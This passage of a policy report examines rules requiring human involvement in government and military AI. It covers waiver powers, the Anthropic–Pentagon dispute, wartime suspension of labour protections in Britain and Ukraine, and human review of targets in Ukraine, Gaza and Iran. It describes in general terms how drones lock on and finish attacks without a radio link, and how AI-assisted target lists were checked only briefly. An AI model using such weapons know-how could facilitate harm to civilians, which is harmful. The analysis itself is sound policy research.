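M-25-21 does not cover national-security systems, which include those used for intelligence work and for commanding military forces. Under NSPM-11, the new policy for these systems should match the civilian rules as far as possible, but only "to the extent appropriate". The civilian safeguards are therefore not binding on these systems, and an intelligence agency could keep human oversight but change the grounds for a waiver, or drop a safeguard it considered inappropriate.

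The waiver power in Homeland Security's Directive 139-08, revised in September 2026, is broader than either of these because it also applies to the department's bans on certain uses.

| Rule | Who can waive it | Stated reason | What the waiver can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Urgent military need | The senior review |
| M-25-21 | An agency's chief AI officer | The safeguard raises overall risk or obstructs critical operations | One or more minimum safeguards for a particular use |
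| Homeland Security Directive 139-08 | The department's chief AI officer | Technical and operational reasons, which the officer must record | Any requirement of the directive, including its bans |

The waiver in the Homeland Security directive does not extend to government-wide policies such as M-25-21. If the department's officer waived its own ban on refusing benefits solely because of an AI result, M-25-21 would still require some form of human oversight if that use counted as high-impact. The officer would need a separate waiver, on stricter grounds, to lift that requirement.

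The comparison fits poorly with the idea that waivers become broader as competition becomes stronger. The Pentagon faces armed rivals, yet its waiver leaves the basic design duty in place. Homeland Security's waiver can remove a ban itself, although no rival gains an advantage when an officer reviews a benefit claim. Administrative convenience and a general preference for faster AI adoption could explain the broader civilian power. The Pentagon's narrow waiver is also less reassuring than it looks, because the rule it leaves in place is vague and the department is due to rewrite it.

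### The Anthropic dispute

A supplier can also require human involvement through its terms of sale, as Anthropic did when it refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to NDTV, the company, which provides AI models for the Pentagon's classified networks, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

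Anthropic's limit on weapons was stricter than Directive 3000.09. Anthropic wanted a person to make the final decision, while the directive accepts human judgment at an earlier stage. If, as the Pentagon says, a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, the limit would have changed little in current operations. The dispute was largely about future uses and who would decide when they became acceptable.

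The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label in procurement law meant mainly for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on military systems. The dispute then went to court. A court can decide whether the government punished a company unlawfully, but the Pentagon could still buy from a competitor that sets fewer limits.

The government's underlying argument is about the chain of command. In its June statement to NOTUS, the Pentagon placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI with the human operator and commanders, "not within the software itself". The concern is serious because soldiers could be in danger if a supplier disabled a system during an operation because it disagreed with their use of it. Voters can also hold a government to account for military policy more easily than they can a company.

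Anthropic's argument also has merit. A company that builds a model may know more than its customer about where the model fails, and a contract is one of the few ways it can act on that knowledge. A supplier does not take over military command by refusing to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. The government can buy another product or develop its own. The argument is weaker if the military already depends on the model and cannot replace it quickly.

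Three months after the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic, NSPM-11 made the government's position a general policy, without naming the company. It directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable, or materially modify an AI system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This requirement also covers the companies' work as subcontractors.

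The policy's wording leaves unclear how far suppliers can still restrict use. A technical block that stops a model from helping with an autonomous attack seems to conflict with the policy. A written promise by the military to keep a human in the loop might not, because it would give the company no means of disabling the model. But adding a right to cancel the contract if the military broke that promise could create a conflict. A company could keep its restriction by declining to bid, but it would lose the work.

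The White House memorandum, NSPM-11, allows one-year waivers when national security requires them, which could let an agency keep buying from a company that insists on human involvement. Such a waiver could help preserve human involvement, whereas waivers usually relax the rules that require it. NSPM-11 also tells agencies to bring in models from several vendors, so over time fewer suppliers should be indispensable enough to qualify for a waiver.

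## The suspension of labour protections in wartime

Most rules that require human involvement in AI are too new for a government to have suspended one through a long war and then restored it. Labour protections have a longer record of wartime suspension. In 1915 Britain suspended the customs that reserved much engineering work for skilled men, and in 2022 Ukraine suspended limits on working hours and several other protections for employees.

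### The war clauses in labour treaties

The *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention* (1919) of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets international labour standards, limits industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 a week in countries that ratify it. Article 14 lets a government suspend the convention "in the event of war or other emergency endangering the national safety". The article doesn't limit how long a suspension can last, and it doesn't require the suspension to be necessary or the government to notify anyone.

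The convention sets stricter conditions for temporary exceptions due to pressure of work than for wartime suspensions. A public authority that allows such exceptions must consult any employers' and workers' organisations concerned, cap the extra hours and require overtime pay of at least one and a quarter times the normal rate. A wartime suspension removes these conditions too, so unless national law preserves the overtime rate, workers can lose it along with the hours limit.

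The revised European Social Charter, a Council of Europe treaty, is more demanding. Under Article F, a country may depart from its obligations in a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must tell the Council's Secretary General what it has done and why, and when the measures have ended. In this report's terms, this is a derogation, which a government can use to justify a suspension in national law.

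Ukraine did not make a formal derogation. When the Ukrainian Parliament Commissioner for Human Rights asked why, the Ministry of Social Policy answered that it had deliberately avoided one because the procedure takes a lot of resources and other countries might see it as a sign of weaker commitment to human rights. The Commissioner published the answer in *Comments on the 15th National Report* (2025).

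Ukraine's decision not to derogate from the European Social Charter had a drawback, since the government never had to file a notice listing the suspended protections and doesn't have to report their return. But the decision also left the Charter fully in force, so the European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors it, could assess Ukraine's wartime hours by its usual standard. In conclusions that the Council of Europe published in 2025, the committee accepts weeks of more than 60 hours only in certain sectors, in exceptional circumstances, for short periods and with safeguards, and Ukraine's wartime maximum is exactly 60 hours.

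### What Ukraine switched off in March 2022

Ukraine's parliament passed Law 2136-IX, *On the Organisation of Labour Relations under Martial Law*, on 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began. The law overrides ordinary labour law wherever the two conflict.

The normal working week in Ukraine is 40 hours. According to *Labor Issues*, a summary by the government investment office UkraineInvest, the first version of the law let employers in any industry raise it to 60. Employers could also cut the weekly rest period from 42 hours to 24. The usual rules on overtime, public holidays and work on rest days stopped applying.

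Employers could limit annual leave to 24 calendar days. At critical infrastructure, such as defence plants and public utilities, they could refuse almost any leave except maternity leave and leave to care for a child under three. They could also suspend parts of a collective agreement without the union's consent.

One of the suspended rules resembles a requirement for human review. Ukrainian employers normally need a union's consent to dismiss a member on certain grounds, so someone outside management reviews the decision before it takes effect. During martial law, this requirement protects only employees who hold elected union posts. Other employees can still challenge a dismissal in court, but only after they have lost the job.

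The most controversial measure allowed employers to suspend employment contracts. Suspended employees remain formally employed but do no work and receive no pay. The law makes "the state carrying out armed aggression against Ukraine" liable for the lost wages, so in practice employees have to claim them from Russia rather than from their employer.

On 13 March the cabinet also suspended scheduled and unscheduled inspections by state agencies, including the State Labour Service. Workers couldn't strike in response because martial law forbids strikes and public protests, according to the *Ukraine Labour Market Profile* (2025) by Ulandssekretariatet, a Danish trade-union development agency.

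There were strong reasons for much of this. Millions of people had fled, employers had lost contact with staff, and some factories no longer existed. If a missile hits a substation at the weekend, the power company needs staff to repair it right away. Kyselova (2024), in *The Restriction of Labour Rights in War Conditions*, calls the March law a forced step, although she criticises Ukraine's labour reforms in general. She cites an estimate that about 65% of enterprises were in areas affected by the conflict.

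### The July 2022 laws and the objections to them

Parliament revised the system within four months. Law 2352-IX, which took effect on 19 July 2022, limited the 60-hour week to critical infrastructure and required employers to raise pay in proportion to the extra hours. It also excluded workers under 18 from the longer hours.

The same law tightened the conditions for suspending a contract. The war now had to prevent both the employer and the employee from meeting their obligations, so a firm could no longer suspend someone who was able to work if it had work for them. An employee or union could complain to the State Labour Service, which could order the firm to cancel the suspension if the local military administration agreed.

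The service could also resume some unscheduled inspections to look for undeclared workers, check whether dismissals were lawful and enforce the wartime law. An employer that corrected a violation fully and on time would not pay a fine.

Other parts of the law weakened workers' protection by amending the Labour Code itself, so they will outlast martial law unless a later parliament removes them. Employers no longer had to pay average wages to staff whom the army had called up, though they still had to keep those jobs open. They could also dismiss someone who had been absent without explanation for more than four months, or whose work had become impossible because fighting had destroyed the workplace.

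Two more laws followed in July. One set up a simplified system of labour rules for small and medium-sized firms, and the other allowed contracts without fixed working hours. Kyselova describes the first as an indirect attack on employees' rights. She objects that an employer and an employee do not bargain as equals, so if the law leaves more to their agreement, the employer will mostly decide.

She also points to a law of May 2022 that parliament had presented as strengthening workers' rights. The relevant article of the code used to begin with a ban on unreasonable refusals to hire, but now begins with the employer's right to choose freely among candidates, even though its title still refers to guarantees for employees. Parliament's lawyers had noticed the contradiction while the bill was in draft.

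The argument over these reforms started before the war. After an earlier government drafted a new labour law, international trade-union bodies sent a mission to Ukraine and obtained promises that the reforms would respect ILO standards and that ministers would consult the unions, according to Scoop's *Ukraine*. In 2021 the European Parliament also warned Ukraine not to improve its business climate at the expense of workers' rights.

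The ILO's general guidance also conflicts with the deregulation. Its Recommendation 205 of 2017, which covers employment during and after conflicts and disasters, advises governments recovering from a crisis to restore or strengthen labour law and labour inspection where necessary, in consultation with unions and employers. The recommendation is not binding, and a government might reasonably argue that a country under daily bombardment is not yet recovering. That argument is more convincing for a 60-hour week at a power station than for a permanent change to hiring rules.

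### What came back while the war continued

Since Law 4412-IX took effect on 14 June 2025, an employer or employee can suspend an employment contract for at most 90 calendar days in total during martial law, unless both agree to extend the suspension. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the contract resumes in full when the suspension ends, and if the parties still cannot meet their obligations, they should end it on one of the usual legal grounds. An employer that calls someone back early must give 14 days' notice, up from 10.

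The cap matters because without it, a contract suspended in March 2022 could have stayed suspended for as long as martial law lasted. But a worker with no other prospects may agree to an extension they don't want, and an employer can dismiss a worker once the contract resumes. A lawful dismissal at least gives the worker a clear status and the final payments the law requires.

Ukraine has gradually resumed labour inspections. From 1 October 2025 the State Labour Service could again investigate complaints of workplace harassment. A bill described in Sud.ua's *State Labor Inspections Are Returning* would also allow inspections over unpaid wages and serious accidents. A single employee's request would be enough for a wage inspection. Most other inspections remained suspended as of February 2026, according to Ius Laboris' *Four years on* (2026), an overview by Ukrainian employment lawyers.

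| Measure | Ends with martial law? | Position by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 60-hour week | Yes | Only at critical infrastructure since July 2022 |
| Limit of 24 days' annual leave | Yes | In force; the ombudsman challenged parts of the leave rules in court in 2024 |
| Unpaid suspension of contracts | Yes, though claims for compensation from Russia survive | Capped at 90 days since June 2025 unless both sides agree |
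| Halt to labour inspections | Yes | Several kinds of unscheduled inspection have returned |
| No average wage for staff called up by the army | No | Part of the Labour Code |
| New grounds for dismissal | No | Part of the Labour Code |
| Three-month limit on court claims for unpaid wages | No | Struck down by the Constitutional Court in December 2025 |

The last row shows that a permanent change can also be reversed. A 2022 amendment set a three-month limit on suing for unpaid wages, where previously there had been none. The Constitutional Court held that the limit deprived employees of a real opportunity to go to court. A worker whose employer stopped paying in the chaos of 2022 may well have missed the deadline before the court ruled.

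Labour protections haven't been restored steadily either. In July 2022 parliament postponed any annual leave above 24 days until after the war. By 2025, according to the Parliament Commissioner, employers could replace those days with unpaid leave. Some employees therefore had a weaker right to leave in 2025 than in July 2022.

There is little evidence of how employers used the longer hours. The State Labour Service recorded no breaches of the 60-hour limit between 2022 and 2025, and the two main union federations received no complaints about it. Employers may have obeyed the law, but the service couldn't inspect freely, and workers who depended on a critical employer, perhaps for protection from the draft as well as wages, had reason to keep quiet.

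Ukraine's Labour Code dates from 1971, when the country was part of the Soviet Union, and Kyselova agrees with reformers that it suits a planned economy better than a modern one. A law of April 2022 called for a draft of a new code within a year, but the Constitutional Court was still ruling on the 1971 code in December 2025. Many of the temporary rules could reappear in the new code, so the end of martial law may not determine which protections employees regain.

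### Britain's suspended craft rules

British craft rules before 1914 were closer to human-involvement rules than hours limits are, because they restricted who could do a job rather than how much an employer could ask of a worker. Engineering unions had built up customs that allowed only men who had served an apprenticeship to run certain machines. Other customs limited the number of apprentices, assigned tasks to particular trades or kept women out of skilled work.

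These customs mattered more as machines improved. A skilled turner could make almost any part on a general-purpose lathe, but by 1914 an operator with a few weeks' training could turn out thousands of identical shell parts on a semi-automatic one. The craft rules kept a skilled man at the machine even where the work no longer needed one, which employers regarded as waste and the unions saw as the only protection for their members' wages.

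The war made skilled men scarce just as the army needed huge numbers of shells. In March 1915 David Lloyd George, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, called union leaders to the Treasury. Most of them signed the Treasury Agreement, in which they accepted arbitration instead of strikes on war work and agreed to relax their craft rules until the war ended. The largest engineering union signed a few days later, after the government had promised to limit employers' profits.

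The unions obtained several safeguards. Employers had to pledge to restore the old practices after the war. A less skilled worker who took over a skilled man's job was to receive the usual rate for it, so that firms couldn't use the war to cut wages. Employers also had to keep a record of each change and let government officials inspect it.

The agreement was voluntary, and many workshops ignored it. The Munitions of War Act, which Parliament passed in July 1915, made it compulsory in factories that the government designated as "controlled establishments". The Act suspended any custom in these factories that restricted production or employment, and made it an offence to encourage others to follow one. It also put the employers' pledge into a schedule and limited the factories' profits to a fifth above their pre-war level.

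Firms then split skilled jobs into simpler ones and gave many of them to women and unskilled men, a practice called dilution. The number of women in the metal trades rose from about 170,000 in 1914 to nearly 600,000 in 1918. Skilled men still set up the machines, made the tools and dealt with faults, so dilution more often made them supervisors than replaced them.

The government dropped one part of the Act before the war ended. A worker who left a munitions job without a certificate from the employer could not take another for six weeks. Workers hated this rule, and after widespread strikes in the spring of 1917, the government abolished the certificates that autumn.

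### How far the old practices returned

The government kept its promise nine months after the armistice, following some pressure from the unions. The Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act of August 1919 gave employers two months to restore the customs they had suspended and required them to keep these in place for a year. An employer who refused could be prosecuted and fined.

The Act largely worked as a legal measure. Most of the women who had entered engineering during the war left it, and skilled men returned to many of the jobs. It is hard to say how much the Act contributed to this, because orders for shells had stopped and many of the diluted jobs had disappeared with them.

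The year of protection ended during a severe slump. In 1922 engineering employers locked out their workers in a dispute over overtime and management's right to run its workshops, and the union lost. According to James Jefferys's *The Story of the Engineers* (1945), a history of the union, skilled men made up about 60% of the workforce in firms belonging to the employers' federation in 1914, 50% in 1921, 40% in 1926 and 32% in 1933.

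Most of that decline came after the restoration. The share fell by ten percentage points over the seven years that included the war and by another 18 in the 12 years after 1921. Part of the change may reflect how firms classified jobs, but ordinary commercial pressure and better machines still appear to have weakened craft rules more than the wartime suspension did, although employers had learned during the suspension what they could do without those rules.

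The history of the craft rules complicates the simple claim that human-involvement rules give way in war. The rules gave way under an emergency law, returned under the 1919 Act, which bound every employer concerned, and then declined in peacetime after the Act expired. While in force, the Act worked much like a collective mandate among British firms, though it did not apply to foreign competitors.

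### What longer hours gained

Suspending limits on working hours is worthwhile only if it increases output, and Britain collected unusually good evidence on whether it does. In 1915, munitions factories often worked 60 or 70 hours a week, including Sundays, and the Home Office relaxed the legal limits on women's hours. Officials worried about exhaustion and set up the Health of Munition Workers Committee. One of its investigators, the physiologist H. M. Vernon, recorded the hours and output of groups of workers over many weeks and found that total output often held steady or rose when factories shortened very long weeks.

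The economist John Pencavel reanalysed these records in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015). Most of the workers were women in repetitive jobs, such as turning and milling parts for shell fuses, so their output was easy to count. Pencavel compared each group's weekly output with its weekly hours, tested several possible shapes for the relationship and allowed for the effect of Sunday work.

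Up to about 49 hours a week, the output of parts rose roughly in proportion to hours. Beyond that point, each additional hour added less than the one before, and output at 70 hours was little different from output at 56. Working through Sunday also reduced output compared with the same number of hours spread over six days.

Nobody assigned hours to the workers at random, and a factory might have scheduled its longest weeks when materials were short or machines were breaking down. But the hours depended mainly on the army's demand for shells rather than on how energetic each worker felt, which removes one common source of error. The records count parts made, so they provide little information about accidents or later illness.

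If Pencavel's figures applied to Ukraine, raising the working week from 40 hours to 49 would increase output almost proportionally, and each further hour up to the legal maximum of 60 would add less. The figures may not apply well to critical infrastructure, because a repair crew waiting for the next attack is useful even when idle, unlike a lathe operator who is useful only for the parts she makes. Tired electricians also make more dangerous mistakes than fresh ones.

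British managers in 1915 believed that limits on working hours reduced shell output, but in the longest weeks they were wrong. An actor in the two-rival example at the start of this report makes a similar mistake if it overestimates the competitive penalty, because it gives up human involvement and gains nothing. The only way to tell whether an army or agency is making this mistake is to measure speed and accuracy with and without the human step, as Vernon measured output under different working hours.

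### Do emergency measures persist?

The best-known argument that emergency powers outlast emergencies is in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the American economist Robert Higgs. He argued that the US government expands during wars and depressions and then shrinks again, but not to the size it would have had without the crisis. This is often called the ratchet effect. Agencies and businesses that benefit from the new powers defend them, voters get used to them, and lawyers can cite them as precedents. For example, President Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under a law that Congress had passed in 1917 to control trade with wartime enemies.

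Critics reply that many emergency powers do disappear. The United States ended nearly all of its rationing and price controls within about two years of the end of the Second World War. The American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) that supporters of the ratchet theory rarely explain why a legislature that could loosen a protection could not tighten it again. They also pointed out that civil liberties in the United States have grown over the long run despite repeated emergencies.

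The British case legally fits the critics' view better, since Parliament restored the craft rules and abolished leaving certificates early. But pub opening hours are a strong example for Higgs's view. The wartime government restricted them, partly to keep munitions workers sober, and pubs in England and Wales still had to close on weekday afternoons until 1988. Unlike the craft workers, drinkers had no union and no signed pledge that the old rules would return.

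The Soviet Union is a harder test because its workers had no independent unions either. During the Second World War it imposed compulsory overtime, and workers who left their jobs in certain areas near the front faced five to eight years in prison. Kyselova reports that the government restored leave and the eight-hour day in July 1945. But a 1940 decree that made it a crime to quit a job without permission remained law until 1956, so Kyselova's conclusion that the wartime rules were eliminated is too generous.

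Evidence from Ukraine partly supports both sides. Law 2136-IX expires on the day martial law ends, apart from its provisions on compensation from Russia, and parliament has already narrowed several of its measures during the war. The changes to the Labour Code do not expire with martial law, and most of them remain. Higgs's theory would predict this, but so would the simpler explanation that reformers already wanted to loosen the code before the invasion and the war made it easier.

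Ukraine restored some protections early, while it was still fighting for its survival, which is surprising if strong competition always defeats such rules. Its wish to join the EU probably helped, since its agreement with the EU commits it to core labour standards. The restored protections may also have hindered the war effort very little. Capping the unpaid suspension of a bookkeeper's contract does not weaken an army, and parliament kept the 60-hour week at critical infrastructure, where shorter hours might have hurt the war effort.

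Suspended labour protections seem more likely to be restored when the suspension has a clear expiry date, the changes are recorded in writing and an organised group wants the old rules back. Britain's craft unions had all three, but were guaranteed the old rules for only one year. There are too few cases to tell which of these conditions matters most. The main test of Ukraine's temporary law will come when martial law ends.

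### Where the comparison fails

Limits on working hours protect workers, who know when they lose a rest day and can complain. Rules that require human involvement usually protect other people, such as a traveller whom a computer has flagged or a civilian near a military target. The traveller may never learn that a person used to check such decisions, and a foreign civilian cannot vote in the country that dropped the check. Governments face much less pressure to restore a rule when the people it protected are scattered, unaware of the change or on the other side of a front line.

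Suspending a limit on working hours lets a government get more work from the same population, while suspending a human-involvement rule lets it manage with less human work. A staff shortage is a reason to do either. But long hours exhaust people, which creates pressure to restore the limit. A machine that has taken over a review doesn't create that pressure, because it doesn't get tired.

Craft rules are a closer parallel to human-involvement rules because they reserved tasks for particular people, but their purpose was different. They required a skilled man at the machine mainly to protect his livelihood, and a newly trained operator often made shell parts just as well. A rule that a person must confirm a face match or approve an attack is meant to improve the decision or keep someone responsible for it. If the reviewer does neither, the case for restoring the rule is weak, whereas a craft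 union wanted its rule back whether or not skilled men did the work better.

Reversal may also be harder. The skilled men who came home in 1919 still had most of their skills, and the machines they had left still had handles and gauges that a person could use. A military that has spent several years without human reviewers may have no trained reviewers left, and it may have bought systems that were never designed to pause for human review. Parliament could order an employer to put a turner back at a lathe within two months, but redesigning a fleet of autonomous weapons so that people can stop them would take considerably longer.

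## Human review of targets in current wars

The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran show how much human review of targets armies keep when they are under fire or in a hurry. None of these armies has announced suspending a rule on human review. They changed how weapons work, how many people check targets and how long each check takes, so most of the evidence comes from captured drones, interviews and leaked investigations.

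### From detection to strike

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match targets with weapons), lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all taken part in the decision before a planned American air strike. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), by Bloomberg reporters in the Los Angeles Times, describes this sequence. With a small attack drone, a single pilot may find a vehicle, judge it hostile and steer the drone into it within minutes.

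| Pressure | What people can no longer do | Would more staff help? |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming cuts the radio link | Steer the weapon or call off the attack at the end | No |
| A missile or drone is seconds away | Approve each interception | Hardly |
| An army wants to strike many targets quickly | Check each target properly | Yes, if the staff have the training and the information |

An army that gives up human review because it has too many targets has usually chosen not to assign enough reviewers, but jamming or the speed of combat may make review impossible.

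### The last approach without a radio link

Most attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio using video from the drone's camera. Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control just before impact. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study drawing on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, explains how engineers work around the jamming.

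The pilot flies the drone towards the target, finds it in the video and locks on from outside the jammer's range. A small onboard computer then tracks the target in the video and steers the drone into it. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module that does this for $50 to $100.

A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. A person has selected the target, but nobody can call off the attack during those 11 seconds, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. Locking on from further away lengthens the gap. ZIR, another Ukrainian system, can lock on from one kilometre, which makes the gap 36 seconds at the same speed.

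Automatic guidance also helps where there is no jamming. The video and control signals can lag by two to three seconds, and in that time a truck doing 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

Russia's cheap Molniya drone uses the same method. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), the operator locks on to a target and the drone finishes the attack if the link fails. Its software follows a moving object that contrasts with the background but doesn't recognise what the object is, so it presumably could not tell if it had drifted from an armoured vehicle to a bus. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model in September 2025, so this kind of guidance is no longer experimental.

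CSIS puts the hit rate at 10 to 20% for drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target, and at 70 to 80% for drones with automatic guidance. The Fourth Law's founder told The Kyiv Independent that the hit rate of one brigade using his products had risen from 20% to 80%, but he called the results preliminary.

Neither claim comes from a published test. Several interviewees in the armed forces and industry agreed on the CSIS figures, and the other claim comes from The Fourth Law, which sells the equipment. CSIS also found that highly skilled pilots hit their targets 30 to 50% of the time by hand, so if the better units got the modules first, some of the improvement is due to the pilots' skill.

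At a hit rate of 15%, an army needs on average between six and seven drones for each hit. At 75%, it needs 1.3, and even if the true rate with guidance were only 30%, it would need just over three. Requiring a pilot to steer all the way therefore puts an army at a heavy competitive disadvantage, much heavier than requiring a pilot only to select the target, as long as the link holds until then.

Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, roughly 0.5% of its total, and that Bondar estimated the country wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

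### Weapons that select their own targets

The Russian V2U, a small attack drone, is more autonomous than the Molniya. It carries a warhead of up to three kilograms and has a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found an Nvidia computer powerful enough to run image-recognition software. Drones from June and July 2025 also contained a mobile-network modem. Bondar reports that those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication.

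The missing modem is good evidence that nobody approved the later drones' targets after launch. It is weaker evidence that the drones selected their own targets, because a drone without a modem can also fly to a place someone chose before launch.

The most direct evidence that V2U drones select their own targets is an incident in May 2025, when seven of them reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. But drones captured a month or two later still had modems, so an operator could have directed that attack. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, which seems about right. She is more cautious about whether the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings, which she calls an inference.

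A draft Russian AI law published in March 2026 would not restrain such weapons, since it exempts defence and security.

Autonomous weapons existed before this war. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and attack radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s. Radars are easier to identify than trucks, however, because they emit a distinctive signal, while a truck carrying ammunition can look much like one carrying bread.

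Manufacturers' claims also warrant caution. Russia's ZALA Aero said its Lancet drone hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone, and descriptions of the upgraded Lancet suggested that AI guides the final dive. But Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

Ukraine may be moving in the same direction as Russia. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes a weapons analyst who says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets they find. RSIS (2026) describes the Hornet's guidance as semi-autonomous. It is unclear from either account whether a person confirms each target before the drone dives.

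Humans still make decisions in attacks that put no soldiers on the battlefield. In April 2026, President Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. In a similar operation in December 2024, people steered the robots by remote control, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

Ukraine also keeps people closely involved when it has time. Before a strike on a Russian oil refinery with the long-range Lyutyi drone, analysts prepare a plan of 15 to 20 pages covering the target, the air defences and the flight minute by minute. An operator then mostly steers the final approach by hand, even when the target is more than 1,250 kilometres away. Refineries are fixed targets, so there is time for this work. Near jammers, the same army gives up human control in the last seconds of an attack.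 This fits the claim that armies keep or drop human involvement depending on how much it hinders them.

### Defence against missiles and drones

A crew facing an incoming missile does not have time for the kind of planning that goes into a refinery strike. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers six kilometres in 20 seconds. If the crew detects it at that distance and approval takes 25 seconds, the approval comes too late. More staff can deal with several missiles at once, but they cannot shorten the time one person needs to understand a warning and decide.

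Before the attack, people can still decide when to switch the defences to automatic, which part of the sky they cover and what counts as hostile. A supervisor may also be able to stop the system after a wrong shot.

Soldiers in the trenches now face the same problem. The Fourth Law hopes to develop sentry drones that would scan the sky in front of a position and launch by themselves at an attacking drone. If the cameras spot an attacking drone 300 metres away, flying at 100 km/h, it arrives in 11 seconds.

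Interceptors mostly attack machines, so a mistake usually does less harm than a mistaken strike on people. But during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software.

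### The claims about Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and the Guardian published accounts by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers of an AI system called Lavender. Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, based on how closely they matched the characteristics of known militants. People with high scores were listed as potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 people.

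That number is how many people the system marked, but it is often misreported. SiliconANGLE (2024) gives it as the number of people who died in strikes based on the lists.

The officers said that human checks often took about 20 seconds and mostly confirmed that the target was a man. They did not have to examine the intelligence behind the score. One said he added nothing to the process except a stamp of approval. Internal checks had reportedly found that at least 10% of the people marked had no apparent link to Hamas, according to International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 such people.

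The Israeli army disputes much of this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the army confirms its intelligence officers use AI, but says the data is only advisory and people make the key decisions. Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender exists, but denied using AI to identify terrorists. The army also said it aims only at military targets and operatives.

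Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) presents both accounts. They are partly compatible, because an army's procedures can leave every decision to a person even if some of those people take only 20 seconds to decide. The disagreement about whether AI identified militants is harder to reconcile, and outsiders cannot resolve it without the army's records.

If the officers are right, the type of check was a bigger problem than the time spent on it. According to Common Dreams, one source told +972 that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a suspect had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Confirming that the target is male would catch almost none of these errors. A reviewer needs information that Lavender did not use, or used badly, such as a recent recording of the phone user's voice.

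The army could have checked the whole list properly. Reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 6,167 hours at ten minutes each. Forty analysts on eight-hour shifts could finish the longer review in under three weeks. The reported haste therefore looks more like a decision about priorities than a necessity imposed by the enemy's speed.

More careful identification would have prevented only some of the civilian deaths. The officers also said that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant, and often bombed targets in their homes (Fortune). If so, people set those limits and would have applied them to correctly identified militants too.

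### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The United States hit more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours of its air campaign, which began on 28 February 2026. Its planners relied on Maven Smart System, software by the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take staff hours, but officials involved in an internal Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that much of that work took several minutes with Maven.

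According to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, the Washington Post reported that American forces also used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in those 24 hours. "Identify" could mean anything from finding an unknown missile site to sorting a list that analysts had compiled years before. The second meaning is more consistent with the Pentagon's denial that its AI selects targets by itself.

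The table shows how much work it takes to review 1,000 targets in a day.

| Time per target | Total work | Reviewers at work at any moment | People needed on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 7 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 42 | 125 |

A military of this size could manage even an hour of review per target, although the reviewers would need training and security clearance. The United States also decided when the war would start, so it could have checked fixed sites in advance. Mobile missile launchers are harder to check because they may move before a reviewer reaches them in the queue.

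The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams do part of this work by mapping where civilians are and suggesting less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Hegseth cut several of these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, shrank from ten people to one.

### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American database still listed it as a military site.

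Commercial satellite images show walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that officials reviewed the building again in later years but did not update that database.

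The New York Times found that the targeting staff used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Images that old would date from around 2019, when the school was already visible in commercial pictures. Either the images were somewhat older, or whoever examined them missed the school.

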